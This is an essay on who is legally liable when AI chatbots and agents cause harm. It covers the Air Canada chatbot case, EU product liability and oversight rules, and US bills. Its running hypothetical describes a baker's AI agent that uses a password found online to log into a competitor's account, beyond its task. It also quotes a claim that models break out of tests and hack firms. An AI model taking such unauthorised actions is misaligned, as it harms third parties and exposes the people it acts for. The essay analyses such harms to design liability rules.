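The best-known ruling on responsibility for a chatbot's error came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Its reply suggested that customers could apply for the discount after travelling. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation*.

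Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, explains that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for the information the chatbot gave customers. Moffatt, the customer, had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and would not otherwise have bought the last-minute ticket at full price. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

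Air Canada would probably have lost even if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was more than a tool. Companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers, so the airline would have been in much the same position if a human agent had given the same advice. Its argument could succeed only if the chatbot was independent enough to be liable itself, and a chatbot has no money to pay a claim.

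Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, and that the chatbot had linked to it (Business Law Today). The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was reliable and another wasn't. This suggests that a company can't always pass the job of checking to its customers, which matters for the notices that tell chatbot users to check important information.

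*Moffatt* is a modest precedent because this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and an employee represented the airline. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody presented evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot. The tribunal didn't need that evidence, since Moffatt had dealt only with Air Canada. If the airline had bought the chatbot from another company, the two could have argued later about who should bear the cost.

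### When an agent does something nobody asked for

Disputes about agents will often involve more parties. In the earlier example, a baker's agent was looking for cheaper flour and logged into a competitor's account with a password it had found online. Suppose the baker got the agent from a small software company, which built it on a large developer's model. The competitor discovers the login and wants compensation.

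The baker can say that she asked for cheaper flour and had no reason to expect a break-in. The software company can say that it supplied a browser and a list of suppliers, and that the model used the password on its own. The developer can say that its terms forbid unauthorised access, that it couldn't foresee every product built on its model, and that the software company had removed an approval step. All of this may be true. To win a negligence claim, the competitor must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, but he can't see the agent's records or the contracts.

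Some scholars would treat the person an AI agent acts for like an employer, who has to pay for certain wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But this kind of liability usually depends on the employee having broken a legal duty, and an AI agent has none. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that this would push courts to overlook the differences between people and AI systems, and that the law should give agents duties of their own. The agent wouldn't pay, but the competitor could base a claim against the baker on the agent's breach. The law could therefore stop treating AI as a mere tool and so hold people responsible more reliably, whereas Air Canada was trying to avoid responsibility.

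The proposal would still make the baker pay, although the baker can do little to prevent the harm. Suppose the agent breaks into an account once in every 100,000 tasks. A baker who gives it three tasks a day would wait about 90 years, on average, to see this happen. A developer whose model performs a million tasks a day should expect ten break-ins a day. They are therefore a predictable cost for the developer, who is also the only one of the two able to retrain the model.

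Product liability is the older legal way for an injured person to claim against a manufacturer. The person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a long argument over whether software counted under the 1985 rules it replaces. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

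The directive covers cases where companies blame each other. If a defective model makes an app defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's supplier, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if the claimant has shown that a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

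However, the directive covers only certain harms to individuals, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It would help a patient whose diabetes app recommended too much insulin, or a family whose photographs an agent deleted. It wouldn't help the baker's competitor, whose losses are commercial, and it wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who lost only money. Free software developed outside any business is exempt. The European Commission also proposed separate rules for fault-based claims in AI cases, but withdrew them in 2025.

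The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes a US bill that would also classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims under federal law. Even then, it wouldn't always be clear whether a system was defective. A ladder with a cracked rung clearly is, but people could disagree about an agent that does well 99,999 times and then breaks into an account. The test in the European directive is what safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody yet has long experience of what to expect from agents.

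### What must the human overseer do?

The EU AI Act tries to prevent harm by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. Its Article 14 is mainly a requirement on how companies design these systems, though people often describe it as a duty on the overseer. The design must allow the overseer to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border work.

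Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even people paid for accuracy followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An employer could have all of this in place and still leave the overseer too little time. If software ranks 600 applicants and a proper look at each takes two minutes, checking them all takes 20 hours, but an overseer with one free hour can check only 30. If the software has wrongly rejected good candidates among the other 570, the overseer's approval makes it look as though a person had considered them, and the employer may find it convenient to blame the overseer. It is fair to hold overseers responsible for a mistake only if they had a real chance to catch it.

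Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2027 for these uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the baker's agent even then, because buying flour isn't on the list of high-risk uses. It therefore leaves out many of the agents that act with the least supervision.

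### Three proposals in Congress

American lawmakers are paying more attention to the developers of the most powerful models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

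Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to test the models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the companies' own staff. The regulator could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

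The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her complaining that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. The act's sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

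Its most important provision for the baker's competitor would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. He is a third party, and nobody intended the login. If the law covered his case, he could claim from the developer without working out whether the baker, the software company or the developer had been careless. Hugging Face would have had a similar claim against OpenAI after the July breach. In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on a separate Trahan proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

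Such a rule would lead to new disputes over what counts as unintended. If the baker had typed "get me the lowest price, whatever it takes", the developer would blame her instruction, and she would say that she meant hard bargaining. Developers would also sometimes pay for harm caused by companies that carelessly removed safeguards from the developers' products, unless courts let them recover the money. Developers would probably respond by raising prices and restricting what agents can do. Some useful products would disappear, but the prices of the others would include more of the cost of the harm they cause.

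### Who gains from the word "tool"?

People who want strict rules for AI companies have good reasons to call AI a tool or a product. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and many other groups warned of catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks from AI. They also argued that technology companies can't be allowed to set their own rules for "the safety of their products". The two claims fit together because a company has to answer for a dangerous product it sells, but might present itself as a bystander if it had released a mysterious new being. *Moffatt* shows that companies will try this excuse even when only a few hundred dollars are at stake.

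The word "tool" can also help companies, as Rodriguez Louro argued about the comparison with calculators. When someone breaks a window with a hammer, people rarely ask who made the hammer. If AI is a tool in that sense, the user takes the blame for any harm. That is unfair to the baker, who gave an ordinary instruction and had no practical way to learn about a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks.

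Rodriguez Louro's criticism is right about hammers but less so about products in general. Car makers are liable for faulty brakes even though cars have drivers, and nobody thinks this makes the car a person. "Product" is a more useful word than "tool" for deciding who pays because it draws attention to the manufacturer as well as the user. But the word helps only where the law gives the injured person a claim. Until something like the SAFE AI Act's liability rule passes, or a court reaches the same result, the baker's competitor may be able to prove exactly what the agent did and still struggle to find anyone who has to pay him.
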